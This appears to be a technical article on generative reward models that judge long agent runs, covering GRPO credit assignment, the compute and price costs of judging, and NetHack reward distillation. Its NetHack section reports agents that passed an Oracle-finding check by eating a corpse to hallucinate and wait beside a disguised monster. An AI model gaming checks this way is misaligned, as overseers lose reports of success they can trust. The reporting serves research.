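# Generative reward models that judge an agent's progress over long runs, and what they cost to run

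## Agents, reward models and what counts as progress

An AI agent is a language model, often one that reads images as well as text, that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting and looking at the result. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward, a number that records how well an attempt went. For a short attempt, one number at the end is usually enough. For an attempt of several thousand actions, that number comes late and carries almost no information about which actions helped. One remedy is a generative reward model, a second language model that reads the record of the attempt and writes a judgment on whether the agent is getting closer to its goal. Researchers often call such a model a judge. Reading a long record can take more compute than producing it did.

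### One run of a game-playing agent

Pokémon games make a good example because they are long and easy to follow. The player walks a character around a map, catches creatures, fights battles with them and earns badges by beating gym leaders. In 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model to an emulator running Pokémon Blue. His project page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), describes how the software works. It takes a screenshot and reads some facts from the game's memory, such as the player's position. It then lays a grid over the screenshot and sends the image and the facts to the model. The model reasons and either answers directly or calls a helper, which is another instance of Gemini with instructions for mazes or boulder puzzles. The software works out from the reply which button to press, presses it, waits for the game to update and takes the next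 screenshot. About every hundred actions, a summary replaces the older messages to keep the model's input from growing without limit. With this software left unchanged, the agent finished the game in 406.5 hours, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, distinguishes the agent proper, which is the model that picks the next action, from the harness, which is the software around it. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy. Newer models can work with much less harness. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) describes a run in which each turn consisted of one screenshot and one decision by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and 2,000 turns took about seven hours.

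A trajectory is the full record of one run. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, write it as

τ = (u, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T)

where u is the instruction, each o is something the agent observed and each a is something it did. If the agent writes out its reasoning before acting, that text belongs to the record too. The part of the record up to some step is a prefix, or history, and h stands for it below. The full record can be much longer than anything the agent had in front of it at one time, because of the summaries. It can also lack things that matter, such as an opponent's plans, which no screenshot shows.

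These records get long quickly. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) ran a competition to play the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader. Their best human player finished this part in 18 minutes, while agents need thousands of steps and millions of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Learning from a group of runs

Reinforcement learning for language models goes roughly like this. The model attempts the same task several times, and because it picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ. Something assigns each attempt a reward. A training program then adjusts the model's weights so that the choices in the better attempts become likelier and those in the worse attempts less likely. The standard method for agents, according to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is Group Relative Policy Optimization,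 or GRPO. It compares each run with the others in its group:

advantage of run i = (reward of run i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an agent tries to win the first badge in four runs and succeeds in one, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5. The winning run gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5, and each losing run gets (0 − 0.25)/0.5 = −0.5. Training then raises the probability of what the agent wrote in the winning run, with weight 1.5, and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the losing runs, with weight 0.5.

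GRPO applies the same weight to every token of a run. If a winning run spent its first 400 steps walking into a wall, GRPO encourages those steps as much as the winning move. It also discourages every move in a run that played well and then lost to the gym leader. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". In *ProCAP*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe that many successful runs by real agents include redundant or flawed actions, and many failed ones contain useful diagnosis.

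Uniform credit still provides a useful signal. Helpful actions turn up more often in winning runs than in losing ones, so over many groups the updates favour them on balance. Chen and colleagues also cite a finding that GRPO's comparison within groups gives some credit to individual steps as a side effect. But this averaging takes many runs, and long runs are too expensive to repeat thousands of times.

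Groups with equal rewards are a worse problem. If the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1, 1, every run equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the four runs. An agent that wins the badge one time in a hundred will fail all four runs in about 96% of its groups (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). The waste is large even on tasks an agent can solve. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, trained a coding agent on groups of eight attempts, and in 43.8% of the groups all eight would have ended with the same result.

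A reward based only on completion can give the same score to runs of very different lengths. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a benchmark that times agents on video games, three models won the first badge of Pokémon Blue: Claude Opus 5 in 160,021 frames of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames.

### Where the reward comes from

A program can check whether the player holds a badge, but developers use a reward model for things a program cannot easily check, such as whether the last fifty button presses were sensible. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main designs. A scalar reward model is a language model with a classifier on top, and it outputs a number directly. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning, and ordinary code then turns the text into a number. In the system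 of Zhong and colleagues, for instance, the judge labels each turn as progress, intermediate or regression, and fixed rules map those labels to +0.5, 0 and −0.6 before combining them with other checks.

Developers can read the reasoning of a judge that writes it out, and can adapt the judge to a new game by changing its instructions, whereas a scalar model would normally need new training. The written judge costs more to run because it must generate every word, and it isn't necessarily accurate. Hu, Shi and colleagues credit generative models with greater reliability, but in their own test, which asked for the better of two long factual answers, general-purpose models from 2025 judging without tools averaged between 51% and 58%, where random guessing would get 50%. A much smaller model that the team trained to look things up before answering reached 91%. The test didn't use agent runs, but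 the accuracy of a judge there probably also depends on the evidence it has and its skill at using it.

Reward models also differ in what they reward. An outcome reward is a single reward for the whole run, given at the end. A progress reward is given for getting closer to the goal, before or apart from the final result. Much of the literature uses "process reward model" for any model that scores individual steps. The term comes from work on mathematical reasoning, where a step is either correct or not. Xi and colleagues point out that an agent's actions are seldom correct or incorrect in that way. An action matters because of the position it leaves the agent in. For example, clicking the wrong link does no harm, because the agent can press the back button.

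The simplest progress reward is a list of milestones. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues give +1 for each one reached in Pokémon Emerald. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, uses an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, because pass/fail scoring could not separate an agent that got nowhere from one that did nearly everything but skipped a last verification. Milestones are easy to check and leave little room for dispute. But somebody has to write the list beforehand, and it doesn't measure progress between milestones. The Emerald route to the first gym leader, for example, has fifteen waypoints spread over thousands of steps. Judges can score the steps in between. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score an agent's moves in Pokémon Red within a sliding window of recent play, whether or not it has just reached a milestone.

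### Value, and progress as a change in value

"Closer to the goal" needs a definition, and reinforcement learning has one. The value of a history is the probability that the run will succeed from there:

V(h) = Pr(success | h)

on the assumption that the agent carries on as it usually does. Value therefore belongs to a position and a player together. The same spot in the same cave may be worth 0.9 to a strong agent and 0.1 to a weak one. Nobody can read V off a single run, which yields one success or one failure. To measure it, one would have to restart the agent from the same point many times and count, and Yao and colleagues call that impractical for long tasks.

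Progress at a step is then the change in value:

progress at step t = V(h after the step) − V(h before it)

Adding this up over a run cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final value, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus the value at the start. If the agent begins with a 25% chance of success, total progress is +0.75 in a winning run and −0.25 in a losing one. These numbers match the top line of the GRPO calculation above because the mean reward of a group is an estimate of the value at the start. GRPO estimates the total progress of a run and spreads it evenly over the steps. A perfect progress judge would divide the same total according to how much each step changed the chance of success.

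V already assumes the agent's usual play, so usual play leaves it unchanged on average. By this definition, an agent that always walks competently to the gym makes no progress by doing so. It makes progress when it does better than it normally would. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action measures this improvement. Xi and colleagues show that advantage and change in value are the same when the environment is deterministic. Pokémon battles involve luck, so the two can differ there. For example, a reckless attack that happens to land raises V although it was a poor choice. Many judges use something closer to the everyday meaning of progress, such as whether a turn added anything that the agent kept, which is a different quantity and easier to see in a record.

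The value definition also explains how a step can look useless and still be progress. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that must post a comment on a web page but has not logged in. Opening the login page takes it away from the comment box, but it cannot post without logging in. If the agent often forgets to log in, opening that page might raise its chance of success from, say, 0.4 to 0.7. A judge that measured distance from the comment box would wrongly score this step as negative. Similarly, the route to the first gym in Pokémon Emerald sends the player back through areas already visited. The player also picks one of three starting creatures in the first minutes of the game, and *ASH* (2026) notes that this choice may decide a battle dozens of hours later. A judge could credit the choice only if it knew the game well or could see the later battle.

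### How accurate the score has to be

A judge's score is rarely a true probability, and for some purposes it doesn't need to be. For example, four unfinished runs at the same task might have true values of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while a judge scores each one 0.3 too high, at 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, turns both lists into 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, so the shared error cancels out. Yao and colleagues prove the general case.

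If the aim is only to pick the best run, even the gaps between scores can be wrong. Scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 put the four runs in the right order, so the choice is the same. In training, though, the wrong gaps change each run's weight. With those scores the first run's weight before scaling rises from 0.3 to 0.525, and the second's, which should have been neutral, drops to −0.075. Correct order keeps each comparison between two runs right, but Yao and colleagues warn that errors in the same direction across many groups do not average out. *ProgressCompass* (2026), a test of progress models for robots, measures order and accuracy separately because a model can have either without the other.

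Shared errors can be allowed for only when runs are compared at the same point. Yao and colleagues had their judge score 500 coding runs, one at a time, every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100. The average true value cannot rise like that, because at every step it equals the share of runs that will eventually succeed. The judge was largely giving higher scores to longer runs, so measuring progress as the change from one score to the next would have shown steady progress in runs that were going to fail.

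The accuracy a judge needs depends on how it is used. In training, its scores supplement or replace the outcome reward, so runs with the same ending can receive different credit. When the agent produces several runs, or several beginnings of runs, the system can keep the one the judge scores highest. The system can also use the scores to stop runs that look bound to fail, which saves the remaining steps. This last use judges each run alone, so an error shared by all the scores doesn't cancel out as it does when runs are compared within a group, and a judge that scores everything 0.3 too high will let hopeless runs continue. *EarlyEval* (2026) applies early stopping to benchmark tests. Once its predictor assigns high confidence to success or failure, it ends the run and records the prediction as the result.

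## How grading can cost more than acting

Grading can use more compute than acting, mainly because the judge processes the same parts of a run repeatedly. A game-playing agent processes each new screenshot once, but a judge that scores the game after every turn may process its opening minutes a thousand times.

### The grading ratio

A language model does most of its arithmetic with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations in a forward pass, the calculation a model performs for each token it reads or writes. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs

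operations per token ≈ 2N

A second term grows with the length of the model's context. It is small for short contexts, and the derivation here ignores it.

Suppose an agent plays T turns, and each turn adds ℓ tokens: the new observation, the agent's reasoning and its answer. If the software keeps the model's internal results for everything it has already read, the agent processes each token once, and the run costs 2 × N_agent × Tℓ operations. Let J be the number of tokens the judge reads and writes over the whole run. Some systems ask for several independent verdicts, or votes, and average them, so k votes cost 2 × N_judge × k × J. Dividing the second cost by the first gives the grading ratio:

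grading ratio = (N_judge / N_agent) × k × J / (Tℓ)

At a ratio of 1, the judge uses as much compute as the agent.

Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the active ones. Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter search agent with a judge of 116.8 billion parameters. Only 5.1 billion of the judge's parameters are active for each token, so it needs about a third fewer operations per token than the agent, although it is almost fifteen times larger. All of its parameters must still be held in memory. Training with the judge took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, about two-thirds more GPU time than training without it, which took 8.8 hours on four.

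### A run of 1,000 turns

In a run of 1,000 turns with 1,200 tokens per turn, the agent processes 1.2 million tokens. This example assumes one vote from a judge as large as the agent, and leaves out the text of the verdicts for now.

If the judge rereads the whole record after every turn, it reads 1,200 tokens the first time, 2,400 the second and 1.2 million the last time:

1,200 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 600.6 million tokens

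The grading ratio, which is the judge's cost divided by the agent's, is (T + 1)/2 for this design on a run of T turns. The ratio is 28 for a run of 55 turns and about 500 for a run of about 1,000 turns, so a design that is only wasteful on short tasks becomes too expensive to use on long ones.

*Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges, uses a separate call to judge each step. In each call, the judge receives everything the agent had in front of it at that step, plus what the agent then wrote, which is the same information it would have during a live run. Chen and colleagues find in their survey that researchers are turning to signals for individual steps as runs get longer, which favours frequent judgments.

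Judging less often reduces the cost. With one judgment every 50 turns, the judge reads 60,000 tokens, then 120,000, and so on up to 1.2 million. The total is 12.6 million tokens, or 10.5 times the length of the run. The signal is coarser, though, because each verdict covers 50 turns.

Having the judge read less each time removes most of the remaining overhead. If every judgment covers only the last 50 turns plus a 2,000-token summary of what came before, the judge reads 62,000 tokens twenty times, or 1.24 million, and the ratio is about 1. The ratio is this low because the windows don't overlap. Reading a window of the same size after every turn would take about 60 million tokens, a ratio of 50. A judge with a narrow window can also miss earlier events that the summary leaves out, such as the agent having already solved the same puzzle 300 turns ago.

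Compressing the whole record also limits how much the judge reads. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a program that fits a record into a fixed number of tokens before the judge sees it. It deletes repeated output, then shortens the longest outputs of the least important steps, but keeps the input, type and status of every step. With a limit of 60,000 tokens per judgment and a judgment every 50 turns, the ratio is again 1, and the judge gets an outline of the entire run instead of a detailed view of the end.

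J depends on how much the judge writes, as well as on how often it judges and the size of its window. A 500-token verdict every 50 turns adds 10,000 tokens to the run, less than 1% of the windowed judge's total. The same verdict after every turn adds 500,000 tokens, which raises the ratio by 0.42. If the judge reasoned for 5,000 tokens each time, the ratio would rise by more than 4. Long written reasoning therefore adds a lot to the total unless judgments are rare.

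The remaining two terms, the number of votes and the judge's size relative to the agent's, each multiply the whole ratio. Taking three votes instead of one raises the windowed judge's ratio from about 1 to about 3. With one vote, a judge a tenth of the agent's size lowers it to about 0.1. Developers can get such a judge by distillation, training a small model to reproduce a large one's judgments.

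### Prefix caching

A judge can also assess the whole record after every turn without reprocessing the earlier turns. When a language model reads a token, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. Serving software stores these in a KV cache, which older software discarded after each request. *SGLang* (2023) introduced a system that keeps the cache between requests, organized as a tree of the texts the model has already processed. In this method, called prefix caching, the system finds the longest stored text that matches the beginning of a new request, reuses its keys and values, and processes only the rest. When memory fills up, the system deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest.

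Reusing a stored prefix involves no approximation. In these models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the keys and values for the first 1,000 tokens are the same whatever follows them. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) uses this to show that a model continuing from a stored prefix writes the same tokens as one that reads everything from the start, provided the arithmetic is deterministic and the model always picks the most likely next token.

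In the 1,000-turn example, a judge with prefix caching reads 1,200 new tokens after each turn and writes a 500-token verdict. That makes 1.7 million tokens and a ratio of 1.4, compared with about 500 if the judge reread the whole run each time. Extra votes also add fewer tokens when they share one reading. Three votes bring the total to 1.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.7 million tokens, a ratio of 2.25, while three separate judges with their own caches would reach 4.25. The example program in *SGLang* likewise judges an essay against a rubric of clarity, originality and evidence in three parallel calls that share one reading. If the judge and the agent are the same model, and the judge's prompt begins with the agent's exact context, the judge could in principle reuse the agent's cache and process only the questions and verdicts.

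Prefix caching can reuse a prompt only up to the first token that differs from the previous prompt, as *Context Language Models* (2026) explains. If a judge's prompt opens with "This is turn 412", it differs within the first few words, and the model must read the whole record again. The record should therefore come first and the question last. The start of the prompt also changes when a sliding window moves forward or a harness replaces old messages with a summary. *Context Language Models* proposes a way to reuse the text that survives such edits, which ordinary prefix caching cannot do.

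Caches also expire. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) reports lifetimes of between five minutes and 24 hours, depending on the provider. At the pace of Claude Fable 5's Pokémon Sapphire run, 50 turns take more than ten minutes, so if a judge were called every 50 turns, a five-minute cache would expire between calls.

Lumer's team also measured the savings from caching in more than 500 sessions of agents researching questions on the web. Caching cut the bill by 41% to 80%, depending on the model, and the best setting for each model shortened the wait for the first word by 6% to 31%. Most of the saving came from the agents' 10,000-token fixed instructions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that caching works across providers, but weaker evidence about how well it works on a record that grows to a million tokens.

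### Costs outside the formula

The term that grows with context can be larger than everything else in a long run. It comes from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds a fraction of about

context length / (12 × width)

to the 2N operations, where width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. For a model 8,192 wide, attention doubles the cost per token at a context of about 98,000 tokens. Reading the whole 1.2-million-token record in one pass would cost about thirteen times what 2N predicts, and reading a 62,000-token window about 1.6 times. If the agent keeps its full history too, this penalty falls on both sides and largely cancels. If the agent works from summaries, as the Gemini agent did in Pokémon Blue, only the judge pays it, and the cached judge's ratio of 1.4 is then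 much too low. Models with sparse or linear attention suffer less. There is also a hard limit: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, which the example run passes after turn 768.

The formula also treats reading and writing alike. A model can read thousands of tokens in parallel but has to write one at a time, because each new token depends on the previous one. A 500-token verdict therefore takes about 500 passes in sequence, and each may leave much of the hardware idle. A scalar reward model avoids these sequential passes because it writes nothing. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that no amount of parallel hardware removes this dependence between tokens within a single run. They also warn that rewards for individual steps can turn assessment from one pass over a finished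 answer into "a much heavier verification workload".

Training the agent uses compute in addition to acting and grading. Updating the weights requires a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass needs about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the update takes about 6N operations per token. Training on the whole 1,000-turn run would take three times the compute that produced it. If producing the run takes one unit of compute, acting and learning together take four, and a judge with a ratio of 1.4 adds 35% to that total. A judge with a ratio of 500 would still use far more compute than acting and learning combined. When a system uses the verdicts only to choose between runs or to stop them, there is no update, so the judge's share is larger.

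Hardware use can differ considerably from these operation counts. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained models on coding tasks and, in one experiment, gave 192 GPUs to generating runs and 64 to updating weights, even though updating takes three times as many operations by these counts. Part of the reason is that generation is slow, and the system also discarded 60% of the runs it started. Even so, the update GPUs spent 30% of their time waiting for new runs, and 74% in another experiment. A slow judge, or anything else that further delays finished runs, lengthens the wait.

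How long a judge takes depends on what it reads and writes. In *MCAIR* (2026), which tests ways of catching agents whose stated reasoning doesn't match their behaviour, judge calls took one to three seconds on average for records of about 5,000 tokens or less. Pausing that long after each of 1,000 turns would add 17 to 50 minutes to a run, while pausing for twenty judgments would add a minute at most. An agent that doesn't need the verdict to choose its next move can keep working while the judge runs, and Besta and colleagues describe systems that grade finished runs while longer ones continue. But a verdict that decides whether a run should go on has to arrive early enough for stopping the run to save work.

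Finally, building and checking the judge takes labour. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of computer tasks with human labels for every step, reports more than 5,000 person-hours of labelling for 305 tasks. The team that trained the search agent labelled only 97 search rounds to check its judge. This work happens once, so its cost per run falls as the judge grades more runs.

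### Tokens, dollars and operations

Researchers report a judge's resource use in tokens, dollars or floating-point operations, which are the additions and multiplications that the formula counts. The same designs can rank differently depending on the measure. The table below applies these measures to the 1,000-turn example, with a 500-token verdict at each judgment. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* page, where GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens, $0.40 per million input tokens already in the cache and $10 per million new input tokens stored there for 30 minutes.

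| What the judge reads | Tokens in all calls | Tokens processed | Grading ratio | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, every turn, no cache | 601.1 million | 601.1 million | 501 | $4,825 |
| Whole record, every turn, cached | 601.1 million | 1.7 million | 1.4 | $272 |
| Whole record, every 50 turns, no cache | 12.6 million | 12.6 million | 10.5 | $101 |
| Whole record, every 50 turns, cached | 12.6 million | 1.2 million | 1.0 | $17 |
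| Last 50 turns and summary, every 50 turns | 1.25 million | 1.25 million | 1.0 | $10 |

The second and third rows rank differently by operations than by money. The cached judge that runs after every turn needs about a seventh of the operations of the uncached judge that runs every 50 turns, but costs 2.7 times as much. Each of its calls includes the whole record so far, and the provider charges a little for each cached token on every call. Over the run, the charges for 599 million cached tokens add up to $240. Counting tokens alone makes the cached judge look even worse, because it uses 48 times as many as the uncached one.

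Providers have a reason to charge for cached tokens, since the cache occupies memory and new tokens must still attend to it, but the price can change while the computation stays the same. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut this charge by 75% with Claude Fable 5.1 and left its base prices unchanged. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page now lists the charge at $0.20 per million tokens, which would halve the $240. Long records can also raise the price per token. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, input and cache rates double for prompts above 272,000 tokens, a length the example run reaches after turn 226. OpenAI also takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra's rates for background requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% off for those that can wait eight, although the requests take just as much computation. These discounts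 suit a judge that grades finished runs, but not one that must decide whether to stop a run in progress.

The computer-task benchmark shows the difference with a real judge. Its designers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each run, averaging 144,566 tokens, in a single call and asked which subgoal each step served and whether the step made progress on it. With reasoning off, the judge wrote about 2,000 tokens per run, and grading all 305 runs cost $189. At the highest reasoning setting, it wrote 12,000 tokens per run, and the total cost was $250. That output was 8% of the tokens but, at the prices these totals imply, 29% of the cost.

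At the highest setting, the judge cost an average of about $0.82 per run. The agents it graded cost between $0.15 and $9.56 per run, so if the judge's cost stayed near its average, grading cost from less than a tenth of what the agent did to more than five times as much. The most expensive agent was GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The text it wrote accounts for only about $0.80 of its $9.56, and most of the rest was probably the cost of resending its context at every step. Inefficient caching raises an agent's cost, which makes any judge look cheap by comparison.

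A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the same grading for $15, a sixteenth of the price. It agreed with human labellers on whether the agent had completed a subgoal 91.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the larger judge, Sol. The gap was much wider when the models judged whether each step made progress. On a scale that gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" labels, Luna scored 52.8 out of 100, Sol scored 74.7, and a second human labeller scored 94.1.

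## NetHack: a large model's judgments copied into a small one

NetHack is a dungeon game, first released in 1987, that draws its world in text characters. The player descends through levels that are generated anew for each game, fights monsters, collects items, and starts over after dying. Winning takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. The agents in the NetHack studies below are small neural networks, not language models. They take the screen as input and output a command. They start with no knowledge of the game and need a great deal of play to learn it.

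Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, trained each agent for two billion steps. Their software ran 480 games at once on one GPU, at about 32,000 steps a second, while a language model on a second GPU labelled about 11.5 game messages a second. At that rate, labelling every step of one training run would take five and a half years. Distillation avoids this by having the large model label only a small sample of messages, then training a small network on those labels to supply the reward at every step.

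### Motif: half a million comparisons

NetHack prints a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) treated these messages as captions for what had just happened. To collect them, they trained an ordinary agent on the game's score in ten runs of a billion steps each, and saved 100 games from each run every 100 million steps. That gave about ten million screens, from which they drew 500,000 pairs.

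Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then compared the messages in each pair. It received only the two messages, without the map, the agent's actions or anything that had happened earlier. The prompt contained instructions to recall facts about NetHack, analyse both messages, and name the one more likely to bring progress, or neither. One sentence of guidance mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs. A program searched the reply for the choice, prompted the model once more if it found none, and dropped the pair if the second reply didn't contain one either.

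The next step was to fit a small reward model to these choices. It reads one message, m, and outputs a number, r(m). The standard way to relate such numbers to preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two of them into a probability:

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

For each pair of messages 1 and 2, the loss is

- −log P(1 beats 2), if the language model chose message 1
- −log P(2 beats 1), if it chose message 2
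- −½ [log P(1 beats 2) + log P(2 beats 1)], if it chose neither

and training adjusts the small model to make the average loss as low as possible. Suppose it gives two messages scores of 2 and 0. The first then beats the second with probability 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if Llama 2 also chose the first and 2.13 if it chose the second, so disagreements pull the scores much harder than agreements. For a pair with no preference, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

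Before using the scores as rewards, the team set the lower half to zero to reduce noise from bad comparisons. They also divided each score by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current game, so a second "You kill the newt!" earned an eighth as much as the first. The agent then trained on this reward alone or on a weighted sum of it and the game's own reward.

When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif, they trained each agent for two billion steps. With 500,000 comparisons, that is one language-model call for every 4,000 game steps. The same comparisons can also be used to train any number of later agents.

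An agent trained only on the message reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to how the agents played. The score-trained agent rushed downstairs, where it collected points but met monsters it was too weak to fight. The message-trained agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. In tasks that rewarded agents only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents without the message reward never succeeded, while Motif's agents made substantial progress. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than an older method that rewards novelty, but the older method eventually performed better.

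Part of the advantage probably comes from rewarding events early. The message "The door opens" scores highly before the agent has found anything behind the door, so the reward resembles value, the chance of eventual success. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, found that rewards built from a language model's preferences correlated more strongly with the value estimates of agents late in training than with those of beginners. The judge therefore came closer to estimating value for a competent player than for the agent in training.

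### ONI: labelling while the agent trains

Motif needs a dataset of varied play before it can start, and its dataset came from agents already trained on the game's score. Such agents aren't available for a game without a usable score. ONI, Zheng and colleagues' system, instead labels messages from the agent's own games while the agent trains. New messages go into a queue, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, labels the newest first on a separate machine while the games continue.

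The team compared three ways of turning the language model's answers into a reward. In the retrieval version, the language model labels each message helpful or unhelpful, and a table stores the label. A helpful message earns 1, and a message missing from the table earns nothing. The classification version uses the same labels to train a small network, which can also label messages the language model never processed. In the ranking version, the language model compares pairs of messages, as in Motif, and a rare artifact can earn a higher reward than a few gold pieces.

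Speed fell from 32,000 steps a second to 30,000 with the table and 26,000 with the classifier. Over two billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, the language model labelled about 810,000 messages, or one for every 2,500 steps. It still kept a GPU busy for the whole run, so the grading ratio in GPU time was about 1.

Without any gameplay collected beforehand, the classifier matched Motif on every task except finding a character called the Oracle, where it still did well. The table came close, probably because early games repeat the same few messages. Ranking did not do significantly better than classification. When agents trained on the message reward alone, the classifier beat Motif on three of four measures of progress.

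These tasks needed little from the language model. Using four GPUs for labelling instead of one greatly increased the number of labels but didn't significantly improve the agents. When the team discarded 99% of the labels in another test, the table's performance dropped sharply, while the classifier's stayed about the same. Model size also mattered less than in the original Motif experiments, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced better agents than its smaller versions. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter model did as well as the 70-billion-parameter one on the two tasks they tried.

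One of their baselines used no language model. It rewarded messages whose words were similar to those in a written goal, and it matched or nearly matched both ONI and Motif on the main tasks, so those tasks are weak evidence that a language model's judgment helps. The baseline and ONI differed when the team wrote two opposite goals, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold. The baseline produced two agents that behaved almost identically, because the goals contain nearly the same words, while ONI produced one that concentrated on gold and one that concentrated on fighting.

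### What the message rewards got wrong

The Oracle lives more than five levels down, and the task rewards agents only for reaching her. Motif's agents passed the task's success check about 30% of the time when they trained on both rewards, while no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues watched the games and found that the agents almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared, then killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until it looked like the Oracle, and the check counted this as reaching her.

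The loophole was in the task's check, and the message reward did not encourage any of this behaviour. But it had taught the agent to survive long enough to find the loophole, which agents trained on the task reward alone never did. The team calls this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to reasonable behaviour can lead to bad behaviour when added together. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning produced agents that went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. Under a stricter check that ruled out hallucination, Motif still succeeded, but less often.

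In another experiment, Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to a normal player, but the agents had no commands for using these items. Without the division by repeat count, the agents got stuck in endless loops, seeking items they couldn't use.

The message reward also made agents less likely to kill their pets. Players begin with a pet, and killing it earns points, so agents trained on the game's score killed theirs in 99.4% of games. Agents trained on messages did so in 33.4%, with large differences between training runs. But when the team's prompt asked for agents that "engage in combat", the new reward model started to encourage attacks on the pet. The original reward model had a smaller fault, a general bias towards longer messages.

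### Judging compared with playing

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared using a language model to choose actions with using one to judge progress, on NetHack, the word game Wordle, web tasks and simulated robot tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose actions directly, with the help of worked examples and rounds of self-criticism. Smaller open models acted as judges by supplying preferences, and a conventional agent trained on the resulting reward. The trained agents did much better than GPT-4o on everything except the web tasks, where actions are close to ordinary language and GPT-4o kept up.

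The comparison favours the judges, because the agents they guided had been trained on the task and GPT-4o had not. So the team also trained a language model to act. After supervised training on expert examples, with a budget of a million steps, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 72% for a small agent trained on a distilled reward. The small agent needed no expert examples and about 350 times fewer operations, even counting the judge's. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have since finished whole Pokémon games, so the saving in compute will probably remain true longer than the comparison with GPT-4o.

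The same experiments tested other ways of getting a reward from a language model. Asking for a score from 0 to 5 worked nearly as well as comparisons on the short web tasks but much less well on NetHack. Asking the model to write a reward program worked only where the game exposed suitable facts for the program to read. Comparisons were the only method that worked in all four settings, and agents trained on them performed about as well as agents trained on human-designed rewards. Letting the judge reason in writing before choosing made no significant difference, so a developer could probably skip most of the written reasoning.

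The judge needs correct information about the game. In a version of Wordle with altered colour rules, its preferences correlated very poorly with the true value of each position until the team explained the new rules in the prompt.

### VLM-AR3L: a score and a comparison

Most games don't print captions, so a judge has to work from images. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) applied distillation to screenshots from Minecraft and from simulated robot tasks. For every 1,000 steps of play, the system draws 50 pairs of screenshots from the agent's past play and asks Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash which one better meets a goal such as "milk a cow". The answers train two kinds of small network. One scores a single screenshot, much as Motif's reward model scores a message. The other takes two screenshots and estimates the probability that one is better.

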